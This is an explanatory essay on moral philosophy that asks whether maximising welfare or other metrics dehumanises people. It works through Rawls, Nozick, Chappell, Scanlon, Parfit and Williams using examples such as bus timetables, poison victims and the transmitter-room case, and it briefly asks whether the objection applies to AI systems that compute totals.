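# Does maximising utility, progress or other metrics dehumanise people, and does the objection apply to AI?

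## What the objection says

To maximise a quantity is to choose the available option that makes it largest. Governments try to maximise national income, companies try to maximise profit, and engineers who train AI systems usually try to maximise a numerical score. In moral philosophy, the best-known quantity to maximise is welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that leads to the greatest total welfare. Critics of each practice argue that maximising dehumanises people by making them carriers of a quantity, or inputs to it, and losing something essential in them. This objection combines several claims, which need different evidence and have different remedies.

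### Two bus timetables

Suppose a town council can pay for one of two bus timetables. Three residents stand for everyone who uses the buses. Suppose also that the council has a reliable score, from 0 to 10, for how well each resident's life would go under each timetable.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping buses | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Express buses | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 |

A utilitarian council buys the express buses because they produce a total well-being of 20, compared with 18 for the alternative. Cara, who lives between the express stops, ends up with 2. The council has followed the rule that Venkatesh states and defends in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*: as far as morality goes, choose the option with the most overall well-being.

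In *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), the economist Sen and the philosopher Williams divide this rule into three parts: consequentialism, welfarism and aggregation. Consequentialism is the view that an act's rightness depends only on how good its results are. (According to the encyclopedia entry *Consequentialism* (2020), most consequentialists mean the results that the person acting could foresee.) Welfarism adds that the goodness of results depends only on the welfare they contain. Aggregation, which Sen and Williams call sum-ranking, means adding gains and losses across different people into one total. Someone can accept some of these parts and reject others. A council might care only about how results affect welfare, yet still decline to add up gains and losses. It could instead use the rule philosophers call maximin, comparing the worst-off resident under each timetable and keeping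 the stopping buses because that resident is at 6 with them and at 2 without them.

Each part of the package discards information. Welfarism keeps only a welfare score for each of the three residents. Once the scores are added, the council cannot tell 9, 9 and 2 from 2, 9 and 9, or from 10, 10 and 0, because each set totals 20. Averaging doesn't restore what was lost. Consequentialism then judges acts, rules and institutions by the total, so who did what to whom matters only if it affects the total. Sen and Williams compare persons in this scheme to individual petrol tanks in an analysis of national petrol consumption. The comparison is a little unfair, because Cara's score counted as much as Ana's in the sum, and the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *The Mere Means Objection* (2023) that ending up worse off is different from counting for less.

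### Omission, trade-off and attitude

The omission objection is that a measure leaves out something that matters about people, and maximising the measure destroys what was left out. For example, a school whose funding depends on exam results cuts its music lessons. Anyone who pushes hard on one quantity will give up an unmeasured good whenever keeping it would reduce that quantity even slightly. In the bus example, suppose the council based its scores on journey times, but people also met their neighbours on the slow buses. Scores that counted those meetings might give the express 7, 7 and 2, a total of 16, and the stopping buses would then win.

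Some omissions are harder to repair. Asking people what they want may not be enough to fix a measure of welfare. Sen and Williams point out that a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or the experience to know what it would be like. Strength of desire is also a poor guide to importance. In another of their examples, a man would quite like not to read a certain book, and wants even more strongly that a certain woman should not read it. The strength of the second wish does not make it more important, because he has no claim over what she reads. Defenders of utilitarianism can answer by revising what "utility" means, as the economist Peter Hammond does in the same volume. He grants that the revised quantity may have little to do with what individuals prefer. This protects the theory, but a measure that includes every value anyone thinks of no longer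 gives independent guidance on which values to count.

The trade-off objection is that summing across people wrongs those who lose, even if the measure leaves nothing out. By this reasoning, three brothers wrong their sister if they leave the care of their mother entirely to her because this spares the three of them more, taken together, than it burdens her. The objection rests on what philosophers call the separateness of persons: each person has only their own life, so one person's gain does not compensate another for a loss. If Ana sits through an hour at the dentist to avoid a week of toothache, she gets the benefit herself, but Cara gets nothing from the extra three points that the express buses bring to Ana. John Rawls made this the standard charge against utilitarianism.

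According to the attitude objection, someone who chooses what to do by calculating what would produce the most welfare relates wrongly to other people, or to their own life, whatever the results. For example, a man might visit a friend in hospital because he has worked out that no other use of his afternoon would produce more welfare. The friend gets her visit and no one is worse off for it, yet she might well be hurt to learn why he came. Williams made the objection about one's own life, arguing that maximising deprives people of their integrity.

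These objections are logically independent. Better measurement can answer the omission objection, but not the trade-off or attitude objections. Suppose a more careful survey puts the express buses at 9, 9 and 1. The council now knows that Cara would be worse off than it thought, but the total is 19, so it still chooses the express buses. A runner who ruins her knees chasing a daily step count is harmed by what the count omits, without any trade-off between people. A maximin council protects Cara but does as much arithmetic as the utilitarian one. A council that buys express buses out of habit, without calculating anything, still leaves her with 2.

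The council might try to include these objections in its measure by counting Cara's grievance as a harm and subtracting it from the express total. If it bases the deduction on how bad Cara feels, a large enough number of people like Ana and Ben will outweigh it, and the trade-off objection returns. If it makes the deduction so large that no number of them could outweigh it, it has adopted a limit on what may be done to Cara and expressed that limit as a number. The attitude objection is even harder to include in the measure, because it is about the counting itself.

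### What "dehumanise" can mean

The moral sense of "dehumanise" owes most to Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant distinguishes things that have a price, which can be replaced by an equivalent, from things that have dignity, which are above all price and have no equivalent. In his account, skill and hard work have a market price, while wit and a lively imagination have an "affective" price because people enjoy them. Dignity belongs to morality, and to humanity so far as it is capable of morality. He grounds it in autonomy, the capacity of a rational being to live under laws it gives itself.

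This leads to the rule to treat humanity "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". Because of the word "merely", the rule does not forbid an employer to pay for skill. Kant's example of wrongful use is a man who borrows money on a promise to repay that he knows he will not keep. The lender cannot share the purpose for which the borrower is using him. On this view, an employer does wrong by acting as though the wage had bought the person as well as the work.

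Kant's contrast between persons and things is abstract, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum made it more usable. Nussbaum (1995), in *Objectification*, lists seven ways of treating a person as a thing:

- instrumentality: using the person as a tool for one's own purposes
- denial of autonomy: treating the person as unable to determine their own life
- inertness: treating the person as lacking agency, and perhaps activity too
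- fungibility: treating the person as interchangeable with others of the same type, or with things of another type
- violability: treating the person as something one may break or break into
- ownership: treating the person as something one can own, buy or sell
- denial of subjectivity: treating the person's experience and feelings as something one need not take into account

Nussbaum's main point is that someone or something can be treated in one of these ways without being treated in all of them. A ballpoint pen is a tool that any other pen could replace, but nothing can replace a Monet painting, even though it has an owner and no feelings. Parents deny small children autonomy without using them as tools. Workers under capitalism, as Marx described them, are instruments with no real autonomy, and an employer can exchange one for another or for a machine, but they are not treated as inert,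 since the employer wants their activity. Not every item on the list is always wrong, either. A woman who rests her head on her lover's stomach is using him as a pillow, which is harmless if he does not mind and she generally treats him as more than a pillow. Nussbaum condemns treating someone primarily or merely as an instrument. Doing so does not logically entail the other abuses, but she thinks it can lead to them, as in slavery. Once an owner regards a human being as a tool, the owner struggles to see anything wrong with violence except that it damages the tool.

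The list helps to show which charges could apply to utilitarianism. The theory counts pleasure, pain and desire, so it can hardly be accused of denying people's subjectivity. If the objection holds, it must be because utilitarianism treats people as fungible or as instruments. A manager who counts only output per hour can also be accused of denying subjectivity, because that measure leaves out the workers' feelings.

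Psychologists use "dehumanise" differently, to describe how people perceive one another. The most influential scheme comes from Haslam's 2006 research review, *Dehumanization*, which separates two ideas of what it is to be human. One consists of traits that people think set humans apart from animals, such as civility, self-control, moral sensibility and higher reasoning. The other consists of emotion, warmth, curiosity, agency and depth, which people think are basic to human nature whether or not animals share them. People who deny someone the first kind of trait liken them to an animal, typically with disgust or contempt. People who deny someone the second kind liken them to a machine, typically with indifference.

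In three studies, Haslam and colleagues asked people to rate personality traits on both scales. The two sets of ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated, which is some evidence that the ideas are distinct. In a test of quick associations, participants linked artists more with animals and businesspeople more with automata. Undergraduates also rated themselves higher in human nature than they rated the average student. If Haslam is right, a mild form of likening people to machines happens every day and doesn't require hatred.

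Critics of maximising nearly always object that it treats people like machines. They say the people in the calculation look passive and interchangeable, and seldom that they look like vermin. Haslam finds the same charge in writing on modern medicine, standardised testing, computing and formal economics, but no one in his review had measured whether these practices have the effects alleged. The measures of dehumanisation are also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025) reports that Enock and colleagues found that participants in such studies give pleasant traits to their own group and unpleasant ones to outsiders, regardless of how human the traits seem. It also records the psychologist Paul Bloom's objection that much of the literature uses the word for almost any case of thinking badly of someone.

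### A wrong done and a way of seeing

"Maximising dehumanises people" can be a moral claim that maximising wrongs people, or an empirical claim that those who maximise, or those who live under it, come to see people as less than human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction between theories on which dehumanising someone means harming their humanity and theories on which it means thinking of them as less than human.

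Either claim can be true without the other. Haslam mentions work on doctors who distance themselves from dying patients to cope with the distress, and these doctors may not wrong anyone. A council might leave Cara with her score of 2 while regretting it and thinking of her as fully human. The moral claim has to be judged by arguing about cases. Testing the empirical claim requires data on how people think and behave, ideally with a comparison group that did no maximising, and a thought experiment cannot provide that.

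The philosopher Mari Mikkola defines a dehumanising act as an *indefensible* setback to a legitimate human interest that amounts to a moral injury. Under this definition, calling the express buses dehumanising cannot prove that they are wrong, because one must first settle whether the setback to Cara was defensible. A utilitarian will answer that it was. Others doubt that the word is needed. Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, holds that mistreatment is wrong because it frustrates the victim's interests, whether or not the victim is human.

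### Weighing without replacing, judging without calculating

Many defences of maximising turn on one of two distinctions.

Two things are commensurable if they can be weighed against each other on one scale. They are fungible if an equal amount of one replaces the other without regret, as one banknote replaces another. The two ideas are easy to confuse, and Kant's account of dignity encourages this, since he holds both that dignity has no equivalent and that merely computing or comparing it with a price assails its holiness. Chappell's *Value Receptacles* distinguishes them. Someone who can save either a great painting or an equally great sculpture may judge them exactly equal in value and still be torn, because the other will be lost. Someone choosing between a massage for the left foot and an equally pleasant one for the right has no reason to be torn. In Chappell's terms, the first choice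 calls for ambivalence and the second for indifference. A utilitarian has to weigh people's interests against each other, and so cannot give up commensurability, but perhaps need not treat the people as fungible. That may change the utilitarian's attitude, but it does not change Cara's score.

The other distinction is between a criterion, which is an account of what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is a way of choosing what to do. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes the simplest form of consequentialism as supplying both. On this view, an act is right if it has the best results, and people should decide by estimating results. But a utilitarian can accept the criterion without using the procedure. If visiting friends out of affection does more good than visiting them after a calculation, the criterion favours affection. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*,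 calls this kind of view indirect utilitarianism.

This is a serious reply to the attitude objection, but it has limits. Sen and Williams observe that indirect versions ultimately base every judgement on amounts of utility, so the omission and trade-off objections still apply to them. The reply also works only if the maximiser can set the calculation aside, as a friend can. Software that works out a total at every step cannot do this, because the calculation is its procedure.

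### Four questions for each case

Complaints about maximising come from very different places, but each can be examined by asking what is being maximised and who is doing it. The quantity may be welfare itself or a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what someone cares about. The omission objection is much stronger against a proxy. On who maximises, Sen and Williams note that an individual obviously has choices to make, whereas a utilitarian standard for public policy presupposes a supreme body that chooses for the whole society, which a state need not have. Power also matters, because a person who maximises over their own life can stop.

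Whether a different measure would prevent the loss, or whether it would take a limit, depends on what people lose and who loses it. If the council had only forgotten that people meet their neighbours on the bus, a better survey would fix the problem. If the survey was accurate and the problem is Cara's score of 2, the council needs something like a rule that no resident may fall below 4, which rules out the express buses however many people would like them. Neither remedy would be much help to the friend in hospital, who wanted a visitor who had not calculated the benefit of coming.

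## Two poison victims, one antidote, and whether people are interchangeable

In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell imagines Connie the Consequentialist, who finds two people dying of poison and has only enough antidote to save one. Total welfare would be the same whichever she saved. Both plead with her, and she feels completely indifferent, as if choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell defends utilitarianism, but he thinks Connie is making a deep moral mistake.

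Her mistake is seeing each victim as a replacement for the other, so the case belongs with the attitude objection. Her action isn't the mistake, since one of the two will die whatever she chooses. Some philosophers would want her to toss a coin so that each victim has an equal chance, and a utilitarian can agree to this because it doesn't lower the total. The trade-off objection is about people like Cara, the bus passenger who gets 2 instead of 6 because Ana and Ben gain more than she loses. Critics use the phrase "separateness of persons" for both objections, but an answer to one may not answer the other.

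### One person's prudence, applied to everyone

Rawls (1999) gives the standard statement of the trade-off objection in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. A sensible person will accept a loss now for a larger gain later, and how her satisfactions are spread over her life matters only indirectly. According to Rawls, the most natural way to become a utilitarian is to apply this rule to a whole society. The utilitarian imagines an impartial spectator who feels everybody's desires as if they were his own, weighs them by intensity, and arranges them into a single system. Running a society is then like running a business for profit. It no longer matters who gets the satisfaction, except that when two distributions have the same total, the more equal one is preferred. Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

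He knows that utilitarians have been strong defenders of liberty, but he says they defend it as a rule that experience has shown to be useful. He wants a theory in which no gain to others could make up for one person's loss of freedom.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick made much the same case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that the person sacrificed gets nothing back, and that no larger being called society both suffers the loss and enjoys the benefit. Nozick wrote, "There are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives."

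The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* comments that Rawls and Nozick dismiss utilitarianism too easily. A utilitarian doesn't have to believe in a social being or start from one person's prudence. She can start from the general claim that it is rational to reduce costs, whoever bears them. Prudence is then the special case in which only one person is affected. To block this argument, Rawls and Nozick have to hold that costs and benefits balance only within a life and never across lives, which is what the utilitarian denies.

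The encyclopedia also distinguishes two claims in Nozick: that a person has no duty to accept a loss just because others would gain more from it, and that anyone who imposes the loss wrongs her. Cara may have no duty to volunteer for the worse timetable, but showing that the council would wrong her by choosing it requires a further argument.

Taxation is the usual counterexample. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, quote the utilitarians Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who point out that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need already accepts imposing a cost on one person to benefit another. The high earner gets no compensation. The philosopher David Brink makes a similar point against Rawls, whose egalitarian principles often require the wealthy to make uncompensated sacrifices.

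The tax reply is a good answer to anyone who objects to uncompensated losses as such, but not to Nozick, who opposed redistribution and thought that only a minimal state could be legitimate. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* traces the difference between his politics and Rawls's to their different views of what is morally significant about being a person. The tax reply also doesn't answer a narrower complaint. Taxes for poor relief take from people who will still be better off than those they help. Under the express timetable, the resident who ends up worst off loses so that residents who were doing no worse than she was can gain, so someone can consistently accept the tax and object to the timetable.

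### Receptacles

Singer once described the utilitarian outlook as treating sentient beings as if they were receptacles of something valuable, so that it does not matter if one breaks, as long as its contents can be moved to another without spilling. Critics of utilitarianism have used this image ever since. Chappell finds two complaints in it and answers them separately.

One complaint is that utilitarians care about pleasure and pain and not about the people who feel them. Suppose Bob is in agony, and someone relieves him because she wants the universe to contain less agony, with hardly a thought for Bob himself. Chappell calls this outlook "utility fundamentalism" and agrees that it is perverse, but a utilitarian can instead relieve Bob's pain because it is bad for him. If both helpers became convinced, however strangely, that the pain was good for Bob, the one who cared about him would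 lose her reason to remove it, while the utility fundamentalist would still want it gone.

The other complaint is that utilitarians make Connie's mistake of treating people as fungible. Chappell's answer builds on his distinction between being indifferent and being torn. Even if welfare is only one kind of thing, each person's welfare can be a separate final value, meaning something worth wanting for its own sake. He calls this view token-pluralistic utilitarianism. A utilitarian of this sort has a separate desire for each victim to live, rather than a single desire for as much welfare as possible. Whichever victim she saves, her desire for the other to live goes unsatisfied, so she is torn. By contrast, someone who spends $5 to earn $10 has nothing to regret, because both sums serve a single desire for money.

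Chappell adds that people may well treat the moments of their own lives as fungible. If Ana's hour at the dentist spares her a week of toothache, perhaps she has nothing left to regret. This lets a utilitarian distinguish trade-offs within a life from trade-offs between lives, as Rawls wanted, though only by what there is to regret.

The reply is harder to apply to strangers. Connie can't have a particular desire for the welfare of someone she has never heard of. Chappell lets her rely instead on a general concern for the welfare of people she doesn't know, which stands in for the separate desires she would form if she knew them. That seems reasonable for Connie, who is dealing with two people in front of her and only occasionally has to think about anyone else, but a ministry that sets policy for ten million people has to rely on the general concern almost entirely.

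### Whether being torn changes what anyone does

Chappell grants that his version of utilitarianism gives the same verdicts as the cruder one. He discusses a case that severely tests this, in which saving one of the poison victims would also bring in a dollar. If the two lives are exactly equal in value, both versions imply that we should save that victim because of the extra dollar.

A utilitarian can avoid this by holding that lives are only roughly equal in value, so that a small improvement on one side doesn't make that side better. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who did most to defend aggregation against Rawls's and Scanlon's followers, thought many comparisons of value were imprecise in this way. But Chappell doesn't think utilitarians have to give up exact values. In his view, someone who holds that values are exact and chooses on the basis of the dollar need not be disrespecting either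 victim, provided she feels a separate pull towards helping each. In this case, the difference between respect and disrespect depends entirely on a feeling that the victims may never learn about.

Another case does change the verdict. Suppose someone could be struck down in the prime of life and replaced by a slightly happier person. Simple utilitarianism counts this as an improvement. Chappell suggests that death is bad partly because it thwarts a person's plans and projects, and that this could outweigh the small gain in happiness. Here he has repaired an omission in the measure. The repair holds only while the gain is small, since a sufficiently happy replacement would still tip the balance. (Nozick's "utility monster", an imagined being that gets far more welfare from any resource than people do, exploits the same feature.)

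A council of token-pluralist utilitarians would therefore still buy the express buses, but with regret. Chappell has shown that utilitarians need not see people as interchangeable, which answers critics who say they must. It doesn't answer the objection that the council must not do this to Cara, with or without regret. Chappell would call that an objection to the theory's verdicts, and he asks critics who hold it to stop saying that utilitarians treat people as receptacles. This seems fair, since you can regard someone as irreplaceable and still wrong them.

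The claim that utilitarians use people as mere means fares similarly. According to *The Mere Means Objection*, a utilitarian would give up other valuable things, including her own interests, to spare the victim of a utilitarian sacrifice, and nobody does that for a mere tool.

The philosopher Frances Kamm objects to choices that count against people because they are not useful as means. Suppose a rescuer has medicine for either an adult pharmacist or two children, all three of them close to death, and three more children are seriously ill. If the pharmacist lives, she can make more medicine in time to save those three. A utilitarian therefore saves her, so that four people live instead of two. To answer Kamm, the utilitarian replaces the pharmacist with a machine that can copy the medicine in time for the three sick children. Putting the medicine in the machine saves three children instead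 of two and uses nobody. It would be odd if saving a pharmacist as well made the choice worse.

The answer is convincing about the three children, because their lives decide the matter. It is less convincing as a guide for hospitals. Utilitarians can oppose ranking emergency patients by their usefulness because doctors would do it badly and would stigmatise the people they ranked low. Anyone who thinks even an accurate ranking would be wrong needs another reason. Kantians usually appeal to consent, and say that treating a person as an end depends on what that person agrees to, or could reasonably agree to. That is a rival account of respect, and rejecting it doesn't show that a utilitarian has no respect for persons.

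### Jones and the football match

T. M. Scanlon devised a case in which adding up welfare seems to give the wrong answer about what to do. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, reproduces it from Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Electrical equipment has fallen on the arm of a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour still to run. His injury won't get any worse if he waits. Scanlon expects his readers to think that Jones should not have to wait, however many people are watching. (Bertram, who posted the passage during the 2006 World Cup, joked that this fails as an appeal to common moral convictions.)

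If an hour of shocks were as bad as 100,000 interrupted viewings, a utilitarian would rescue Jones at once if 90,000 people were watching and leave him there if 110,000 were. Scanlon's original explanation of why this is wrong was that complaints have to be compared one at a time. No single viewer has a complaint anywhere near as strong as Jones's, and the viewers' complaints can't be added together.

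Maximin also protects Jones, because he is the worst-off person in the story. The philosopher Thomas Nagel's moral rationale for the rule was that when interests conflict and no result will be acceptable to everyone, we can consider each result from each person's point of view and choose the one that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it hardest to accept. Taken literally, maximin has absurd consequences. In an example from Chappell and Meissner, it favours giving a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth over preventing a nuclear war that would begin after that person's death.

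Refusing to add up benefits also gives odd results when the benefits are large. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, supposes that doctors can give either one person twenty more years of life or a thousand other people five more years each. The thousand would gain 5,000 years between them, and Parfit plausibly thinks that together they have the stronger moral claim.

Parfit himself explains the transmitter room by saying that Jones has a stronger claim because he is so much worse off than the viewers. On this "priority view", the same benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but we still add up the weighted benefits. In the bus example, suppose every welfare point up to 5 counts double. The stopping buses then score 11 for each resident, a total of 33. The express scores 14, 14 and 4, a total of 32, so Cara keeps her bus. But if a fourth resident gained as much from the express as Ana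 does, the totals would be 44 and 46, and the express would win. The priority view raises the number of gainers needed to outweigh Cara's loss, whereas under maximin no number would be enough.

The same is true of Jones. Whatever finite weight his pain receives, some number of viewers will outweigh it. Chappell and Meissner accept this and suggest that the remaining discomfort comes from scope insensitivity, people's well-documented failure to respond to differences between very large numbers. This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for someone who thinks the viewers' enjoyment has no bearing on the rescue, because on her view the number of viewers doesn't matter.

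Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve have raised the separateness objection against the priority view, because it gives extra weight to the badly off even when an act affects only one person and nobody else has a competing claim. Parfit (2012) replies to them in *Another Defence of the Priority View* and considers whether it matters morally if an act can affect one person or several.

### A year for one person or a minute for a million

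Parfit's best-known argument for adding up small benefits begins with a principle many people find attractive, that it is better to give one person an extra year of life than to give any number of other people an extra minute each.

He imagines a community of just over a million people and applies the principle once for each of them. To make the sums exact, suppose there are 1,000,001 people. In each choice, either one named person gets a year, which is 525,600 minutes, or each of the other million people gets one minute.

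| | Each single choice | After one choice for every person |
|---|---|---|
| The year | 525,600 minutes to one person | 525,600 minutes each, or 1 year |
| The minutes | 1 minute to each of 1,000,000 people | 1,000,000 minutes each, or about 1.9 years |

If the community always chooses the year, each person gets one year. If it always chooses the minutes, each person gets nothing when the choice concerns her own year but gains a minute on each of the other million occasions. Parfit rounds a year to half a million minutes, so these minutes add up to two years. Following the attractive principle, and so always choosing the year, therefore leaves everyone worse off. He gives a parallel case about pain, in which sparing one person a year of pain each time, instead of sparing everyone else a minute, leaves everyone with an extra year of pain.

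Clearly the community shouldn't choose the year a million times. Whether it would be wrong to choose it once is less clear, and a commenter named Doug raised this under Chappell's blog post *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration (2012)*. Giving someone fifty doses of a painkiller in fifty minutes would be wrong, he pointed out, but giving one dose may be fine. Chappell answered that the doses interact, since the effect of each depends on the others. The value of a year for Bob doesn't depend on whether Jim has already had a year. If each choice has the same value whatever happens in the others, the value of a single choice equals the average over all of them, so the minutes are better even once. (This assumes ordinary minutes. A minute added to someone's deathbed might be worth very little.)

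Doug then suggested that the number of repetitions might still affect what people could reasonably object to, even if it doesn't affect the value of each choice. Chappell agreed that this was possible but said he was more interested in which outcome was better.

The suggestion deserves more weight than Chappell gives it, because repetition changes what Rawls and Nozick cared about. By the end of the series, each person has given up one year and received nearly two, so their own gains more than make up for their loss. After a single choice, one person has given up a year and received nothing, while a million others have gained a minute each. Someone who believes that compensation matters can accept Parfit's conclusion about the series and still favour giving one person the year in the single case. To rule this out, the utilitarian has to assume that we should choose the better total, which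 is what the two sides disagree about.

Even so, the argument matters in practice. Governments make thousands of small decisions, and if the burdens fall on different people each time, always protecting whoever has the most at stake may leave nearly everyone worse off. But the argument doesn't support a policy whose burdens fall on the same people every time, as they would on Cara if she lived between the express stops and lost out whenever the timetable was revised.

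### Harsanyi's theorem

Parfit's argument relies on gains and losses evening out over time. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a sum from premises that don't mention adding people's welfare at all. He assumed that each person's preferences are consistent in the way expected utility theory requires. This means that one can give outcomes numbers, called utilities, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average. He assumed that society's preferences, or those of someone judging on its behalf, are consistent in the same way. His last premise was that if every individual is indifferent between two options, society is indifferent too. From these he proved that society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

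W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

A constant may be added without changing the ranking. If society must also prefer any option that some people prefer and nobody opposes, all the weights are positive.

A case with two people shows why the premises lead to adding up utilities. One option gives Ana and Ben a utility of 5 each, and another gives 10 to the winner of a coin toss and 0 to the loser. Each expects 5 either way and is indifferent, so society must be indifferent too. Society values the coin toss at the average of its values for "10 for Ana, 0 for Ben" and "0 for Ana, 10 for Ben". If it gives Ana and Ben equal weight, these two outcomes are equally good, so each must be as good as 5 for both, and society can't place extra value on equality between them.

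Amartya Sen doubted that this result amounts to utilitarianism, and the economist John Weymark developed the doubt in 1991. Harsanyi's numbers represent preferences among gambles and need not measure how well people's lives go. Suppose Ana and Ben are both cautious, and each is indifferent between a guaranteed welfare level of 25 and an even chance of 100 or 0. If 100 has a utility of 10 and 0 has a utility of 0, then 25 has a utility of 5. Under the theorem, with equal weights, society is indifferent between 25 each and 100 for Ana with 0 for Ben. A utilitarian adding up welfare would compare totals of 50 and 100 and give everything to Ana. The two approaches would agree if welfare were simply what such gambles measure, but the theorem doesn't establish that. It also doesn't show that the weights must be equal, which requires a way of comparing one person's utility with another's and a reason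 to treat them alike.

Rawls's complaint also applies to the premise that society's preferences must have the same structure as a single person's. Under that premise, a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either of them, so someone who thinks Connie *ought* to toss a coin between the two poison victims has to reject the premise.

### Counting people without summing their welfare

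Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, calls his earlier ban on all aggregation between people a mistake. His theory, contractualism, judges an act by whether someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Suppose the tide is rising, with one stranger on one rock and five on another, and a rescuer can reach only one rock. If one person's complaint may be compared only with one other person's, the two sides are even and the rescuer may save the single stranger. Scanlon now thinks this restriction fails contractualism's own standard because it ignores the reasons of the other four.

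His new account lets numbers matter without adding lives into a total. If three strangers are on one rock and four are on the other, any one of the four could, on this account, reasonably reject a principle that allowed the rescuer to save the three. Each of the three has the same kind of reason to want to live as she does. But the three other people on her own rock have equally strong reasons, which counterbalance the reasons of the opposing three and leave nothing to set against hers. The same reasoning applies to each of the four, so each is wronged if the rescuer goes to the smaller group.

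Scanlon now argues that, in the transmitter room case, reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. A rescuer need not weigh a stranger's passing enjoyment against severe pain. Even if the television company promised its viewers uninterrupted coverage, Jones's pain releases it from that promise, so there are no broken promises to add up. The viewers' enjoyment does count when the company schedules routine maintenance, which it should do at an hour when few of them are watching. A simple utilitarian sum would give their enjoyment the same weight in both cases.

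Scanlon has no general test of relevance, and no satisfactory general rule for when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones. He concedes that relevance is broadly a moral question, which makes his theory less explanatory than he had hoped. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, likewise argues that reasoning person by person leads to a partly aggregative view, though he thinks Scanlon's earlier solution to the problem of numbers fails. Van Gils (2019) finds that views based on relevance work only when there are no more than two groups of competing claimants. A third group could cause trouble if, for example, headaches count against broken legs and broken legs count against deaths, but headaches do not count against deaths.

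Steuwer's *One by One* stays closer to the original objection. He holds that respecting the separateness of persons means considering each person's point of view separately, including their moral relations to one another, and he remains sceptical of aggregation. If he is right, Chappell's reply is incomplete, because Connie may have a separate desire for each victim's welfare, but she still weighs them all from her own standpoint, as Rawls's impartial spectator does.

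But looking at a choice from each person's side does not automatically protect anyone. Parfit imagines that Grey could give an organ to White. Grey would lose a few years of life and White would gain many more. The case has only two people, so it does not involve adding up small benefits. White still seems to have the stronger complaint if Grey refuses, although most people think Grey may keep his organ.

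Scanlon answers that people have to consider what it would be like to live under a general principle. If anyone who would benefit more could demand an organ, White could keep his new one only until such a person needed it. Everyone also has a strong reason to want secure control over their own body. A utilitarian can value this security too, and Scanlon borrows the idea from John Stuart Mill. But if a rule protecting it matters only because the rule tends to raise total welfare, a utilitarian has no reason to follow the rule when breaking it would raise the total further, all effects included. Scanlon thinks the person whose security is at stake could reasonably reject a principle that allowed every such exception.

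Scanlon thinks we should be able to tell anyone who loses out that we took her reasons as seriously as everyone else's. The utilitarian council thinks it can already say this to Cara, because her score counted for as much as Ana's. Scanlon would ask whether Cara could reasonably reject the principle behind the decision, and even on his view the answer is not obvious. Ana's gain of 3 is not trivial compared with Cara's loss of 4, so it is probably relevant, and if enough residents gained as much as Ana, Cara's objection might be unreasonable. She would have a much stronger case against a timetable that lowered her score by the same 4 points to save everyone else a few seconds.

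## George, Jim and whether maximising costs people their integrity

Cara and Jones might lose out from someone else's calculation. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Williams (1973) was more interested in the person who does the calculation and has to act on it. Replying to the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, he argued that maximising is an attack on a person's integrity, meaning that it separates what people do from the convictions their actions ought to come from.

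### A job in a weapons laboratory and a captain's offer

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to go out to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will probably push the research along faster. He is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

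Jim is on a botanical expedition when he walks into the square of a small South American town. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty random inhabitants to deter protests against the government. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured foreign visitor, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

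A utilitarian will find it obvious that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. Williams thinks the answer about George is wrong. He supposes that the utilitarian is "probably right" about Jim, but denies that anyone could find this out just by asking the utilitarian's questions.

The trade-off objection hardly applies to Jim. If he chooses his victim by lot, each captive's chance of dying falls from certainty to one in twenty, and the one he shoots would have died anyway. Nobody in the square is in Cara's position. If there is something wrong with finding the answer obvious, it must concern what the utilitarian asks of Jim.

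### Other people's plans and one's own

The argument starts from what Williams calls negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, it makes no difference whether I bring one about or let someone else do so. Jim is then as responsible for twenty deaths if he refuses as for one if he accepts. Williams grants that the victims' relatives could truthfully tell Jim he could have prevented the killing, but denies that Jim would have made it happen. Pedro would do the shooting, with intentions of his own, and a captain who told Jim "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying.

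A utilitarian has the general project of bringing about the best outcome, but this project would be empty unless people also had other projects for it to promote. Some of these are ordinary desires, such as for food or comfort. Others are what Williams calls commitments, to a person, a cause, a career or an institution, and someone may build a whole life around one. People with commitments may well be happier than people without them, but a commitment isn't itself an attempt to be happy, because people have to care about something other than happiness before they can get happiness from it.

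If George decides as a utilitarian, he counts his commitment as one possible source of satisfaction among many. The rest of the sum depends on what other people want and are about to do. If the rival had been lazier, the total might have come out the other way and George could have kept his principles. Williams says this makes George "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and the best available decision. He thinks it absurd to demand that a man step aside from what his life is about whenever that would maximise utility.

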